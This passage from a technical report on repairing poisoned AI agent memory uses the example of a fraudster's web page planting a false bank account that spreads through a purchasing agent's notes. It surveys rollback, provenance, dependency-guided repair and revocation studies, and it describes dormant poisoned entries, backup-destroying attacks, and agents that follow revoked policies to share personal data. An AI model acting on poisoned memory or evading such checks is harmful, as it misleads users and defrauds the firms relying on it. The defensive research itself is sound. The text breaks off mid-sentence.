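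- **A user's confirmation** is only as good as the user's own source. If the user got the 90-day figure from the agent's last report, asking the user to confirm it brings in nothing new.

It seems better to store what was checked than a general mark such as "verified". A later reader who finds "Alder confirmed the 30-day terms by phone on 3 March" can see exactly what the check covered, whereas a tick beside a note could mean anything from a phone call to a comparison with another note.

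Outside checks take time and money, so a firm can't check everything. Chen and colleagues tested whether the timing of the checks matters. Their usual test starts with nine false entries out of ten. They added a fixed number of entries known to be true, either all at the start, evenly throughout, or all at the end. The table gives the share of runs that ended in capture, meaning that more than half the store was false. When no true entries were added, 47% of runs ended in capture.

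| True entries added | Early | Evenly | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Adding 15 true entries early more than halved the capture rate, while adding them late barely changed it. Even 45 late entries made no difference.

Part of the reason is dilution. Adding one true entry to a store of $n$ entries multiplies the false share $f$ by $n/(n+1)$. Fifteen true entries added to a store of ten, before any other writes, multiply it by

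$$\frac{10}{11} \times \frac{11}{12} \times \cdots \times \frac{24}{25} = \frac{10}{25} = 0.4$$

so the false share falls from 90% to 36%. Adding the same 15 entries to a store of 145 multiplies the false share by 145/160, or 0.91. In a store of 1,000, the factor would be 0.985.

Dilution alone can't explain the result. Every schedule adds the same number of true entries, so if the agent's writing didn't depend on what it read, the final store would have the same share of false entries whenever the true ones arrived. Timing matters because the agent copies what it reads. After 15 early true entries, a random read of eight would include about three false ones instead of seven or eight, and the five models mostly write the truth after a read like that. Those answers then become true entries in the store. Late true entries arrive after the agent has already written most of its own.

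Each percentage in the table comes from only 15 runs, so a single run changes it by about seven points. The 27-point fall, from 47% to 20%, was also smaller than the 33 points Chen and colleagues had set as their target in advance. The 47% was probably low by chance, since 79% of runs ended in capture when they repeated the test on 44 other topics without added true entries. The order of the schedules is more reliable than the size of the differences, because it held for all five models in the 15-entry test and again in a larger test with 45, 75 and 120 true entries and 220 runs per schedule.

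Each of these stores concerned a single fact, so "early" means soon after that fact first appears, not early in the history of the whole store. For the purchasing agent, the best time to phone Alder is when the new account number first appears, before the agent has written summaries that include it. The experiment also assumes that every check gives the right answer. A false entry that passed an early check would presumably gain the same advantage.

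### Telling the agent that a note is unverified

An agent may still need to read unchecked notes that are stored separately, and those notes can be labeled with a warning to be careful. The evidence on whether such warnings work looks contradictory at first.

Chen and colleagues labeled each entry with its origin. They expected the labels to reduce capture in mostly false stores, but this happened in only two of the five models. The rate of copying falsehoods fell from 80% to 22% in one model but rose from 31% to 58% in another.

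They then varied how well the labels matched the truth. Accurate labels helped and misleading ones did harm. Scrambled labels, which kept the same wording but carried no information, were also harmful. In all five models, their results were closer to those of misleading labels than to those of accurate ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that labels change the outcome only if they correlate with truth, but they failed to show that the effect grows steadily with that correlation.

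In a loop like this, the label "written by the agent" is little help in judging whether an entry is true, because that depends on whether the entries the agent read were true. A label recording the result of an outside check would be much more informative.

More encouragingly, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* (2026) reports that a warning that another agent had written the stored context reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The figure comes from the abstract of a conference talk by Shub Argha of the software company Arcade.dev. According to Argha's *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, the warning also tells the agent that the context may be out of date. The abstract does not specify the models, the number of trials or the kind of contamination, so the figure is weak evidence about how well such warnings work elsewhere.

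The two results are compatible, because the tests differ in several ways:

- Argha's warning applies to stored context in general and tells the agent to be cautious. Chen and colleagues' labels gave the origin of each entry and left the agent to decide what that implied.
- A cautious agent needs something else to rely on. Argha's design includes guidance on checking context when the agent reads it, and records the state of the relevant files so that the agent can tell if they have changed. The agents in Chen and colleagues' test had only the eight entries.
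- Argha's figure measures one kind of contamination, whereas capture is the result of 150 rounds of reading and writing.

A general warning can also make an agent distrust good notes, as happened with one model in the web-browsing tests by Chen, Bai and Yuille. Argha's abstract reports the reduction in contamination but not whether the agent used sound context less.

Even if 33.3% is right, the warning still failed in a third of cases. The Agentic AI Foundation calls this "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". It recommends assigning risk to a memory according to how the agent will use it, since a note good enough to help explain something may not be good enough to authorise a change to a live system. The same distinction is useful for self-written notes. The purchasing agent could keep m3 as a reminder to ask Alder about a possible change of bank, while ordinary software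 prevents m3 from supplying the account number for a payment. That restriction would hold even if the agent ignored the label.

### When a false note gets through

Some false notes will pass any of these checks, so it helps to plan how to find them later. *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, covers both checking outputs before storage and finding false ones afterward. Before an output enters memory, it recommends scoring the output against a reference text, with a stricter threshold for safety-critical uses, and having a second model review outputs that depend on complex reasoning. It advises against relying on the generating model's own uncertainty estimates, because fabricated output can sound confident.

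AWS recommends storing each entry with its confidence score and the result of the check. If the system later detects an invented fact, it should flag everything the agent wrote during that session for another check and tell other agents to discard what they may have read. AWS gives no measurements of how well this works.

Flagging by session is simple, because the software only has to record when the agent wrote each entry. But it can flag sound entries and miss ones that repeat the error. If someone discovered that m3 was false, the system would flag m3 and any sound notes from the same session. It would miss m4 if the agent wrote its weekly summary in a later session, even though m4 contains the same account number.

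## Snapshots, version histories and rollback

When a false entry gets past every check, the most direct repair is to put the store back to how it was before the entry arrived. That is possible only if the store has kept its past states. Four terms describe how it can do so:

- An event log is an ordered list of every change to the store, which software adds to but never edits.
- A version is the state of one entry, or of the whole store, after a particular change.
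- A branch is a separate line of versions that starts from an earlier one.
- Rollback makes an earlier snapshot, or saved copy of the whole store, the state that the agent reads from.

Rollback differs from deletion, forgetting and correction. Suppose the purchasing agent's mistaken summary overwrites m1, so the store now lists Alder's payment terms as 90 days. Deleting the entry leaves the agent with no payment terms. Forgetting, in which entries lose weight with age or disuse, may eventually remove the mistake, but it would remove a true entry in the same way. Correction changes only the 90 to 30, but someone has to know the right figure. Rollback restores the old text even if nobody remembers it, but it also removes everything written since.

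### Replaying a log or saving full copies

A store can recover an old state by starting from nothing and replaying its event log up to the chosen moment, or by loading a full copy saved at the time. A log takes little space but is slow to replay. Full copies load quickly but take up a lot of space. If an agent makes 1,000 writes that each add one entry, the log has 1,000 records, while a full copy after every write adds up to

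$$1 + 2 + \cdots + 1000 = 500{,}500$$

stored entries. A common compromise is to save a copy every so often and replay only the events after it. With a copy every 50 writes, the copies hold 10,500 entries, and restoring any version means replaying at most 49 events.

Replay is harder when a language model writes the entries. If the log holds only the original conversations, the model has to extract and summarise them again and may write something different the second time, so the log needs to record what the agent wrote. Logs also expire. AWS's AgentCore Memory draws its long-term memories from a raw record of unchangeable, timestamped events. Developers must set those events to expire after 1 to 365 days, according to *Memory*, AWS's reference page for the service, so nobody can replay events older than the limit they choose.

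### Versions of one entry and versions of the whole store

Some systems keep a separate history for each entry. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes how Memory Bank saves a new revision every time an entry changes and has a command to restore a single entry to an earlier revision.

Restoring entries one at a time can produce a combination that never existed. Suppose the firm moves to a new warehouse, and the agent updates the delivery address and then the delivery hours. Someone later reverses only the address:

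| Entry | Before the move | After the move | After reversing the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | Old warehouse | New warehouse | Old warehouse |
| Delivery hours | Before 10 am | After 2 pm | After 2 pm |

The store now contains instructions for suppliers to deliver to the old warehouse after 2 pm, a combination that was never correct. Each entry has a genuine history, so checking the entries separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Restoring a version of the whole store avoids it because both entries are restored together.

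But a new combination of entries isn't always a mistake. The firm wants the purchasing agent's store to hold m1 and m5 without the fraudster's account number, a combination it has never held before. Reversing one entry does harm when other entries depend on it.

### ChronoMem

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built a memory system that versions the whole store and lets users ask for an undo in ordinary language. Each time the agent writes to memory, the system:

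1. adds the change to an event log;
2. saves a snapshot of the whole store;
3. writes a short description of the new version, covering what changed, the type of change and when it happened;
4. moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version.

These steps form a single database transaction, so a crash can't leave the write half done. The agent can read only from the version that HEAD points to. To roll back, the system restores the old snapshot, points HEAD at it and deletes all later versions.

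A user might ask to "go back to before we heard about Alder's new bank". ChronoMem searches the version descriptions in two ways, by keyword and by embedding similarity, and combines the two rankings:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}(v)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{embedding}}(v)}$$

Here $r$ is the version's position in each ranking. A version that is fifth in both rankings gets a score of 0.031, which is higher than the 0.029 for a version that is first in one and twentieth in the other. A second model then reorders the highest-scoring versions, and the system picks the top one.

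Su and colleagues tested this on LoCoMo and on MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark in which information arrives bit by bit. The agent took in a whole conversation and then received an undo request that didn't mention version numbers or dates.

| Benchmark and method | Right version first | Right version in top five | Choice within two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, combined search only | 12.0% | 28.1% | 17.9% |
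| LoCoMo, full ChronoMem | 20.5% | 38.9% | 31.2% |
| MemoryAgentBench, combined search only | 24.3% | 53.8% | 40.5% |
| MemoryAgentBench, full ChronoMem | 33.4% | 60.2% | 58.0% |

(The paper's text gives 39.4% and 65.2% for the first two figures in the last row.)

ChronoMem beat the simpler methods but still chose the wrong version about four times out of five on LoCoMo and about two times out of three on MemoryAgentBench. Real requests may be harder, since the team discarded test requests that didn't point to a single version. Rolling back to the wrong version also deletes the versions after it, and someone would have to rebuild them from the event log. It would be safer to show the user the top few candidates and ask which one to restore. ChronoMem also accepts an exact version number, so users who know it don't have to rely on the system's choice.

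The team then tested whether the agent behaved as if the later events had never happened, by having three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answer questions after the rollback. The table gives the range across the three models. The LoCoMo score measures how closely the wording of an answer matches the correct answer.

| What the model received | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
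| The undo request, with memory unchanged | 1–3% | 0–1% |
| The full history, with an instruction to ignore the later part | 14–21% | 15–25% |
| Passages found by similarity search | 19–29% | 31–36% |
| Memory restored by ChronoMem | 31–39% | 45–55% |

So restoring the memory worked better than telling the model to disregard what it had read. Summaries written after the rollback also improved, but by less.

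These scores are weaker evidence that the agent had lost access to later events. On MemoryAgentBench, the models answered about half of the questions correctly, even though the system found the exact version only a third of the time. Many of the correct answers probably came from the wrong version, which is unsurprising because neighbouring versions share most of their entries. A more direct test would count the answers that used later facts. The paper describes such a check but gives no figures.

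### Returning to the state before m2

The purchasing agent wrote its five entries in order, so the store has had five versions. The first holds only m1, and m2 is in all the others. Rolling back to the first version removes m2, m3 and m4, along with the fraudster's account number. It also removes m5, the genuine delivery address.

No other version avoids this, because every version that contains m5 also contains m2. The firm would have to return to the first version and add m5 again from the event log. That is easy with one entry, but with hundreds, someone has to decide which later entries the bad one did not influence.

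A branch makes this safer. The firm can start a branch at the first version, add m5 there and switch the agent to it, while the old versions stay available for inspection. ChronoMem doesn't support branches.

Rollback works only if the snapshots survive the attack, and an attacker who controls the agent may be able to delete anything the agent can delete. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tests recovery with backups stored under the agent's own user account and under a separate protected account. Some of the attacks it tests destroy every backup they can reach. It measures lost legitimate updates separately from whether the restored files match the originals exactly, because an exact restore can still lose legitimate updates made after the snapshot.

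### What a rollback leaves in place

Restoring Monday's memory doesn't recover money the agent paid the fraudster on Wednesday. If the agent also paid a genuine invoice on Wednesday, it may pay that invoice again, because the restored memory has no record of the first payment.

Developers of agent software usually advise making outside calls safe to retry, so that a repeated request has no further effect. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works only if the second request is identical to the first. An ordinary program would send the same request again, but an agent composes a slightly different one, which the server treats as new. A small experiment in the paper confirmed that this can cause duplicate payments and let an agent reuse credentials it has already used up. The paper also cites independent reports of the problem from users of several agent frameworks.

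The second risk also affects Louck's single-use authorisations. If a rollback also reverts the record that an authorisation has been used, the authorisation becomes valid again. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record of irreversible actions, which the software checks after a restore. The agent then either gets the recorded result instead of sending the request again, or explicitly starts a new branch.

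The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offer any form of rollback. It argues that restoring an earlier state can itself introduce corruption, for example by bringing back a permission that someone had revoked. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) likewise distinguishes restoring an agent's state from confirming that the security-relevant facts in it still hold.

**Search indexes.** Many stores keep a separate index for retrieval. ChronoMem updates its index only after the rollback has finished, and doesn't guarantee that the update succeeds. If it fails, a search could still return m2. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that traces of a deleted entry can remain in compressed memories. It describes a benchmark, MemCut, that checks for deleted information both by ordinary search and by giving a model the surviving records directly.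 An entry that no longer appears in search results can still be recoverable from those records.

**Text the model has already read.** A session that loaded m4 before the rollback still has the account number in its context window, and the agent could write it back into the clean store, so the firm also needs to end or rewind open sessions. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, can rewind a session. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, the model no longer sees the undone requests, although they stay in the log for auditing, but the command doesn't restore information shared across a user's sessions or anything in outside systems. IQAI, which publishes a separate framework with a similar feature, warns that rewinding leaves entries in memory services such as vector stores, so m2 can remain in long-term memory after a session is rewound.

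If a second agent has copied m3 into its own store, rolling back the first agent's store doesn't change that copy. The second agent could later pass the number back to the first.

### How long to keep snapshots

A snapshot taken after m2 arrived contains m2, so rolling back to it doesn't remove the fraud. The firm needs a snapshot from before m2 arrived, which may no longer exist if m2 went unnoticed for long.

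Suppose the store takes a snapshot every $s$ days and deletes each one after $R$ days, and someone discovers the bad entry $d$ days after it arrived. The last clean snapshot is then up to $d + s$ days old, so the firm can be sure of having one only if

$$R \ge d + s$$

For example, the agent might read the fraudster's page on day 0, pay an invoice on day 20 and hear from Alder on day 60 that the money never came. With daily snapshots, the firm would have to keep each one for at least 61 days. The rollback would also lose about two months of genuine entries, or about 300 if the agent writes five a day. Keeping snapshots longer makes it more likely that the firm has a clean one, but doesn't reduce this loss, which grows the longer the fraud goes undetected.

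Attackers can lengthen the delay by planting dormant entries like the one in *Trojan Hippo*. If a firm keeps snapshots for 30 days and an entry stays dormant for 40 days, the firm has no clean snapshot to restore.

Keeping fewer of the older snapshots saves storage. Daily snapshots for a year make 365 copies, while daily snapshots for the last month and monthly ones before that make about 41. But the last clean snapshot may then be up to a month older than the contamination, so a rollback loses up to a month more of good entries.

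### Requests to erase personal data

Laws that entitle people to have their personal data erased conflict with keeping a long history for security. Suppose m5 is an employee's home address and the employee asks the firm to delete it. Removing m5 from the current store leaves it in the event log and in every snapshot taken since it arrived. If the system takes a snapshot after every write, 500 later writes create 500 more copies to edit, and editing them breaks any hashes that protect the history from tampering.

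A rollback can also restore the address. If the firm erases m5 on Friday and returns to Wednesday's snapshot the following week, the agent will have the address again unless the firm also removed it from that snapshot. To prevent this, the firm could store the identifiers of erased entries separately from the snapshots and erase those entries again after every rollback.

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, offers two kinds of deletion. A soft delete, the default, preserves the history for audits, and a hard delete is for requests under GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Munirathinam reports that an existing memory system, Cognee, doesn't return its internal record identifiers when a developer adds data through the public interface, so outside software can't delete individual records.

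Anthropic's memory stores offer another compromise, called redaction. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, redaction removes the text of an old version but keeps the record of who changed the entry and when. It doesn't work on the current version, so the firm would first have to change or delete the entry. Redaction also blanks the hash of the text, which is sensible because anyone with the hash of something as short as a phone number could try every possible number until one matched. After redaction, nobody can roll back to the old text.

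### What deployed systems offer

The companies' documentation uses similar names for quite different features. Of these four, only Letta's MemFS versions the whole store. It keeps an agent's memory as text files in git, the version-control system that programmers use for code.

| System | What a version covers | How to go back | How long versions last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Memory Bank | One entry | A rollback command | 365 days by default, but at most 48 hours after the entry's deletion |
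| Google ADK rewind | One session | A rewind command | Undone requests stay in the session's log |
| Anthropic memory stores | One text document | Copy the old text back | 30 days, and longer for recent versions |
| Letta MemFS | The whole store | Git | As long as the repository exists |

Google's 48-hour limit helps with erasure but could be a serious problem after an attack. When Memory Bank generates memories from new information, it can delete an existing entry that the new information seems to invalidate. If m2 led it to delete the entry with Alder's real account number, the firm would have two days to recover that entry from its revisions. If Memory Bank updated the entry instead, the old number would remain available for a year. Developers can also label revisions with their data source, and Memory Bank saves what it extracted from the source before merging it with existing memories.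 With m4, the saved extract could show the account number before the agent combined it with the payment terms.

Anthropic's memory stores have no restore command, but each store keeps its versions even after the entries they describe are deleted. Someone could rebuild a store as it was on a given day from each entry's last version before then, if those versions still exist. According to Anthropic's technical reference *Memory Versions*, each version identifies whether a user, a session or another program made the change. For m3, the version would identify the session in which the agent wrote the note, and the firm could look in that session for the web page. To limit memory poisoning, Anthropic recommends read-only access to any store the agent doesn't need to change.

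Letta describes a routine maintenance process that runs in the background, reviewing recent conversations and saving what seems important. It works in a separate copy of the files, similar to a branch, and merges its changes back automatically. A mistaken lesson can therefore reach the main memory without anyone approving it, but it can be reversed using the git history. Agents that run only on a user's own machine need their own backups.

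AWS also uses the word "branch", but AWS's *Branch* defines it as a way to organise events into different conversation paths, which is different from an alternative version of long-term memory. HKU SPACE's *Building smarter AI agents*, a republished AWS article, explains that the service marks outdated memories as invalid instead of deleting them immediately. Since March 2026, developers can also receive a notification whenever a memory record is created or changed, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces streaming notifications for long-term memory* (2026). A firm could use these notifications to keep its own history of changes where the agent can't reach it.

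### OWASP Agent Memory Guard

OWASP's free Agent Memory Guard combines snapshots with detectors that try to keep out bad entries. Help Net Security reports that it compares hashes to detect changes to entries that should never change. It also looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked passwords or personal data, changes to protected entries, and unusually large entries. The operator's policy determines whether the software allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks each suspect entry. If a bad entry gets through, the operator can roll back to a snapshot.

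The published test set has 40 attacks and 15 harmless cases. The detectors caught 37 of the attacks and raised no false alarms, with a typical delay of 59 microseconds. Two of the three missed attacks were access tokens slightly longer than the pattern the software looks for. The third was a 58,913-byte file, just under the size limit.

The test is small, and the project selected the attacks by hand. With 15 harmless cases, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The rules are also public, so attackers can write attacks that avoid them. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, calls the current detectors "a first layer" and plans tests with attacks designed to evade them.

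None of the detectors checks whether an entry is true, so m2 would probably pass. If the software redacted account numbers as personal data, it would redact Alder's real one too. Protecting the entry with the real number would stop the agent from overwriting it, but the agent could still add m2 as a new entry.

A related test set, Inspect Evals' *AgentThreatBench*, measures how agents behave when their memory is already poisoned. Ten of its 24 cases concern memory, and they include contradictory facts and planted instructions. The agent has to give the right answer without repeating the attacker's text. That text sits alongside genuine content in the easier cases but replaces it in the hardest, so the agent has nothing in that part of its memory to check the text against.

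Snapshots can also contain harmful memories that the detectors missed. If m2 passes the checks and the operator then saves a snapshot as "known-good", a later rollback to that snapshot will restore the fraudster's account number.

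## Removing a bad entry and everything derived from it

If the firm deletes m2, the only entry that came straight from a web page, the fraudster's account number is still in m3 and m4. A search for where to send Alder's money would return both, so the agent could still pay the fraudster.

Deletion works better when a false entry has no copies. In *MemPoison*, most answers corrupted by a planted entry returned to normal once the entry was no longer in the retrieved text. But *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* points out that a single item can leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, stored lessons and shared stores.

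*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured what six existing memory systems do after someone deletes, corrects or invalidates a source. Between 70% and 94% of the affected entries stayed available to the agent. TierMem, one of the six, left 88% to 94% available even though it links each summary to the raw pages behind it. Such links are little use for repair unless software follows them when a source changes.

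### Truth maintenance and database recovery

AI researchers worked on this problem long before language models. According to McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990), Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis described a truth maintenance system, a separate module that manages a program's beliefs. Doyle explains that such systems record what the program inferred from what. These records, called reasons or justifications, let the system trace the consequences of a change.

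In a store that worked this way, m2 would be the justification for m3, and m1 and m3 together would be the justification for m4. Withdrawing m2 would leave m3 without a justification, so the system would withdraw m3 as well. m4 would then lose its only justification, and the system would withdraw it too. m1 and m5 would stay. If a signed contract also contained everything in m4, m4 would have a second justification and would stay.

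Johan de Kleer's 1986 version attaches to each belief the sets of starting assumptions that would support it. The system can then immediately identify which beliefs survive when an assumption fails. This is similar to Green and colleagues' polynomials, in which m4 has the provenance $u \cdot w$, where $u$ is the user's message and $w$ is the web page.

Database researchers later studied how to recover from malicious transactions that a database has already accepted. A complete rollback removes them but also undoes legitimate work. The researchers instead proposed tracking reads and writes to find the affected transactions, which are those that read a value written by a malicious transaction or by another affected transaction. The database then undoes the malicious and affected transactions and keeps the others.

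Both methods are harder to apply to an agent. A database can record exactly what a transaction read and wrote, and can usually rerun it with predictable results. An agent's log shows what the model read but not which parts it used, and the model may write something different when rerun. Truth maintenance would also withdraw all of m4, including the correct payment terms, because it treats a belief as a single unit.

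### Dependency-guided repair

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, adapted these ideas to agents. Their method starts after an agent has given a wrong answer and someone, or some other software, has identified the bad memory entries behind it. It then has five steps:

1. Build a graph of the user's messages, the memory entries and the agent's own steps, such as claims, plans, tool calls and answers. The links come from identifiers that the software recorded while the agent ran, so no model has to guess them.
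2. Trace forward from each bad entry, starting at the step that wrote it if the log contains one. A later step counts as affected only if a recorded dependency connects it to the bad entry.
3. Check whether each affected claim, plan, answer or entry has independent support, meaning a source that the fault didn't reach. Keep those that do.
4. Delete the bad entries. Quarantine an unsupported entry if it repeats a detail, such as a number or date, that appears in a bad entry but in no clean one. Mark unsupported steps as invalid.
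5. Rerun the invalid steps that the final answer depends on, along with the steps that wrote the bad entries, and write a new answer.

One of their cases resembles the purchasing agent's 90-day mistake. A customer-support agent had correctly stored that an order had shipped and that its refund window was 30 days. When the agent updated this summary, it changed the window to 45 days. The system traced forward from the update and found 21 affected items, including four answers. It deleted the bad summary, reran the update from the original entry and gave the user the right figure. It kept four other entries that were derived from the bad summary but had independent support.

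### One good parent is enough

The method does less well on the fraudster's account number. Suppose someone has identified m2 as bad:

| Entry | Affected by m2? | Other support? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | No | Not needed | Stays |
| m2 | Diagnosed as bad | Not considered | Deleted |
| m3 | Yes | None | Quarantined |
| m4 | Yes | m1 | Stays, with the false account number |
| m5 | No | Not needed | Stays |

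m4 survives because one good source is enough. Wang and colleagues call the check "deliberately lenient" and give a similar example, in which a plan that fixes both a destination and a budget survives on the strength of a source for the destination alone. In the notation above, m4's provenance is $u \cdot w$, but the check treats it as $u + w$. Setting $w = 0$ gives 0 in the first case and $u$ in the second. m3 might escape too, because if the software counts m4 as a clean entry, the account number is no longer a detail found only in bad ones.

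The firm can avoid this by also listing m4 as bad. The software would then delete m4 and rerun the weekly summary, which should give the 30-day terms without an account number. In another of the study's cases, three entries held the same false button label, as a raw observation, a derived fact and a short answer. The system repaired all three, but the diagnosis had named each of them.

Rerunning the step that wrote a bad entry works when the agent misread a good source, as it did with the refund window. But m2 is an accurate copy of a false web page, so rerunning its step on the same page would probably produce m2 again. The method takes a list of bad memory entries as input, and that list can't include a bad page.

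### Recovery and recurrence

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 artificial cases in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They planted four kinds of fault: corrupted entries, outdated entries, entries about another user, and summaries that had drifted from their sources. They gave every method the identities of the bad entries.

An answer counts as recovered if it contains all the expected facts and none of the false ones. To measure recurrence, the team loaded the repaired store from each recovered case into a fresh agent and asked the last question again.

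| Repair method | Recovered | Recurred | Genuine entries kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete entries used in the failed run | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Ask a language model to plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| The same, but rerunning nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

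Dependency-guided repair recovered more answers than its strongest rival and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But the recurrence rate covers only recovered cases, so it must be combined with the recovery rate to show what share of all cases were recovered and stayed repaired. That share was about 63% for the dependency-guided method ($0.853 \times 0.734$) and 68% when a language model planned the repair ($0.773 \times 0.879$). Rerunning nearly everything gave 78% but took more than four times as many calls. For a firm that will keep using the same store, this combined share matters more than the recovery rate.

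Outdated entries caused most of the recurrence. Among recovered cases, 78% of those with outdated entries failed again, compared with none of those with corrupted entries. One likely reason is that the first repair can still use the old conversation, but the fresh agent has only the store, which may lack the newer fact.

The comparison also depends on the model. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the dependency-guided method recovered one case fewer than the language-model planner, but its recurrence was slightly lower (9% versus 11%). With Qwen3.6-27B, the dependency-guided method did better on both measures.

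The test provides little evidence of how well the method cleans up derived entries. Of the 143 derived entries the method considered, 141 passed the lenient support check, and the method quarantined none. Removing the check raised recovery slightly, to 88.0%, and lowered the share of genuine entries kept to 98.6%. The good results therefore come mostly from deleting entries that someone had already identified as bad and rerunning the steps that wrote them.

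Rerunning tools can bring in new evidence. In one shopping case, a false price in memory made the wrong shop look cheapest, and only this method recovered, because it repeated the price comparison. But some tool calls, such as payments, aren't safe to repeat, so the method needs tools whose effects can be reset or compensated for.

### Withdrawing first and rebuilding afterwards

Zhao and colleagues' MemoRepair system, by contrast, withdraws a bad entry and everything descended from it before deciding what to save. m4 therefore becomes unavailable immediately, even though m1 supports half of it.

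The system then tries to rebuild each withdrawn entry from evidence that is still valid. It can repeat a calculation, have a model write a new summary, or leave the entry out. A rebuilt entry returns to use only if it passes a set of tests and the system has also rebuilt any affected entries it needs. If m2 is deleted, the system has nothing left to rebuild m3 from. It could rebuild m4 from m1 alone if the new summary doesn't require m3.

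Rebuilding costs model calls, so the system chooses which entries are worth the effort. If rebuilding entry $i$ has value $w_i$ and cost $c_i$, it solves

$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \qquad \text{with } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the system rebuilds the entry and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose Alder has supplied the right account number, so that m3 can be rebuilt, and m4 needs the new m3. With $\lambda = 1$, let m3 have value 1 and cost 2, and m4 value 5 and cost 3. m3 isn't worth rebuilding for its own sake, since $1 - 2 = -1$. But rebuilding both gives $-1 + 2 = 1$, so the system rebuilds both. A standard algorithm for cutting a network in two at the lowest cost finds the best combination exactly.

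With complete records, no affected entry stays available, because the system has withdrawn them all. The harder part is getting useful ones back. Zhao and colleagues report that MemoRepair restores 91% to 94% as many entries as a system that tries to rebuild everything, at 57% to 76% of the cost. That sounds better than it is, because trying to rebuild everything doesn't restore much either. The table shows the share of candidate entries that MemoRepair rebuilt successfully:

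| What happened to the source | ToolBench (tool use) | MemoryArena (long tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted it | 22% | 5% |
| Someone corrected it | 45% | 33% |
| A tool it relied on changed | 37% | 17% |

Correcting a bad entry works best because it provides a correct value from which to rebuild the entries derived from it. So the firm would recover more of its memory by phoning Alder for the right number than by only deleting the wrong one.

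The choice of tests for rebuilt entries also matters. Checking only the entries' format let through 89% of the bad ones, and checking only that they still worked on a task let through 30%. The full set of checks let none through, but MemoRepair can't guarantee that an entry which passes will be right in every later situation.

Both dependency-guided methods rely on complete lineage, and small gaps do a lot of damage. Zhao and colleagues removed a random share of the links and counted how many affected entries stayed available:

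| Links missing | Affected entries still available | $1 - (1-p)^{19}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The last column comes from a simple model that fits these results fairly well. In the model, finding an affected entry depends on 19 links, each missing with probability $p$, and losing any one of them hides the entry. Real records are probably missing more than 1% of their links, since Liu and Zhao's checks suggest that parent lists are often incomplete.

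Repairing the store also doesn't repair a model trained on it. In a test with a model trained on tool-use records, withdrawing stored entries stopped the agent from using outdated ones but left most of the outdated knowledge in the model's parameters. Removing that knowledge took a separate round of training.

### Whether the agent stops seeing a withdrawn entry

Quarantine and withdrawal work only if retrieval excludes the affected entries. Murshed found that Graphiti's default retrieval doesn't check whether Graphiti has marked a statement as superseded. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems and measured what agents do as a result.

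They gave each system an old policy and a newer one that replaced it. In one of nine scenarios, the old policy let the firm send personal data to outside vendors and the new one forbade it. An agent then searched the store and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The systems failed in three ways:

- Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 recorded no revocation when the new policy arrived as ordinary text.
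- Zep recorded some revocations but didn't show them to the application, which therefore couldn't filter on them.
- Graphiti showed the mark to the application but returned the revoked policy anyway. Mem0 did the same when the researchers switched off its default filter.

The third failure could be tested in full, with the revoked policies correctly marked in advance. In both systems, the revoked policy ranked above its replacement in every scenario, and agents chose the unsafe action in 43% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which fact was superseded. Filtering out revoked entries before the agent read them lowered the rate to zero.

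That zero holds only as long as the agent writes nothing to memory. In a further test on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took the runs in which an agent had followed the revoked policy and stored its decision as a new entry. New agents then worked on related tasks with the filter on, and chose the unsafe action 72% of the time at the first task, 80% at the second and 83% at the third. The filter hid the revoked policy but not the decision based on it, which had not itself been revoked. In the same way, m3 would remain after m2 was revoked.

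The effect was much smaller when Graphiti used its normal process to select what to keep. Only 22 of 358 decisions remained as active entries, and the unsafe rate with the filter was 8% to 13%. So the danger depends on how faithfully a system records its agents' decisions. An application that logs every decision as a memory is closer to the first case.

Having another agent review the decision didn't help much when both agents read the same unfiltered store. The reviewer also chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs where the executor had chosen it.

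Shen and colleagues also built a guard that checks for conflicting facts and withholds the older one. It helped in some cases where the store had recorded no revocation, but it would not suit the purchasing agent, because the fraudster's number is newer than Alder's real one and the guard might withhold the real one.

### Measuring a repair

A repair can fail by leaving bad entries behind or by removing good ones. Munirathinam combines both in a test called PurgeBench, which plants 30 bad entries of five kinds in a store and runs a cleaning procedure. The score is

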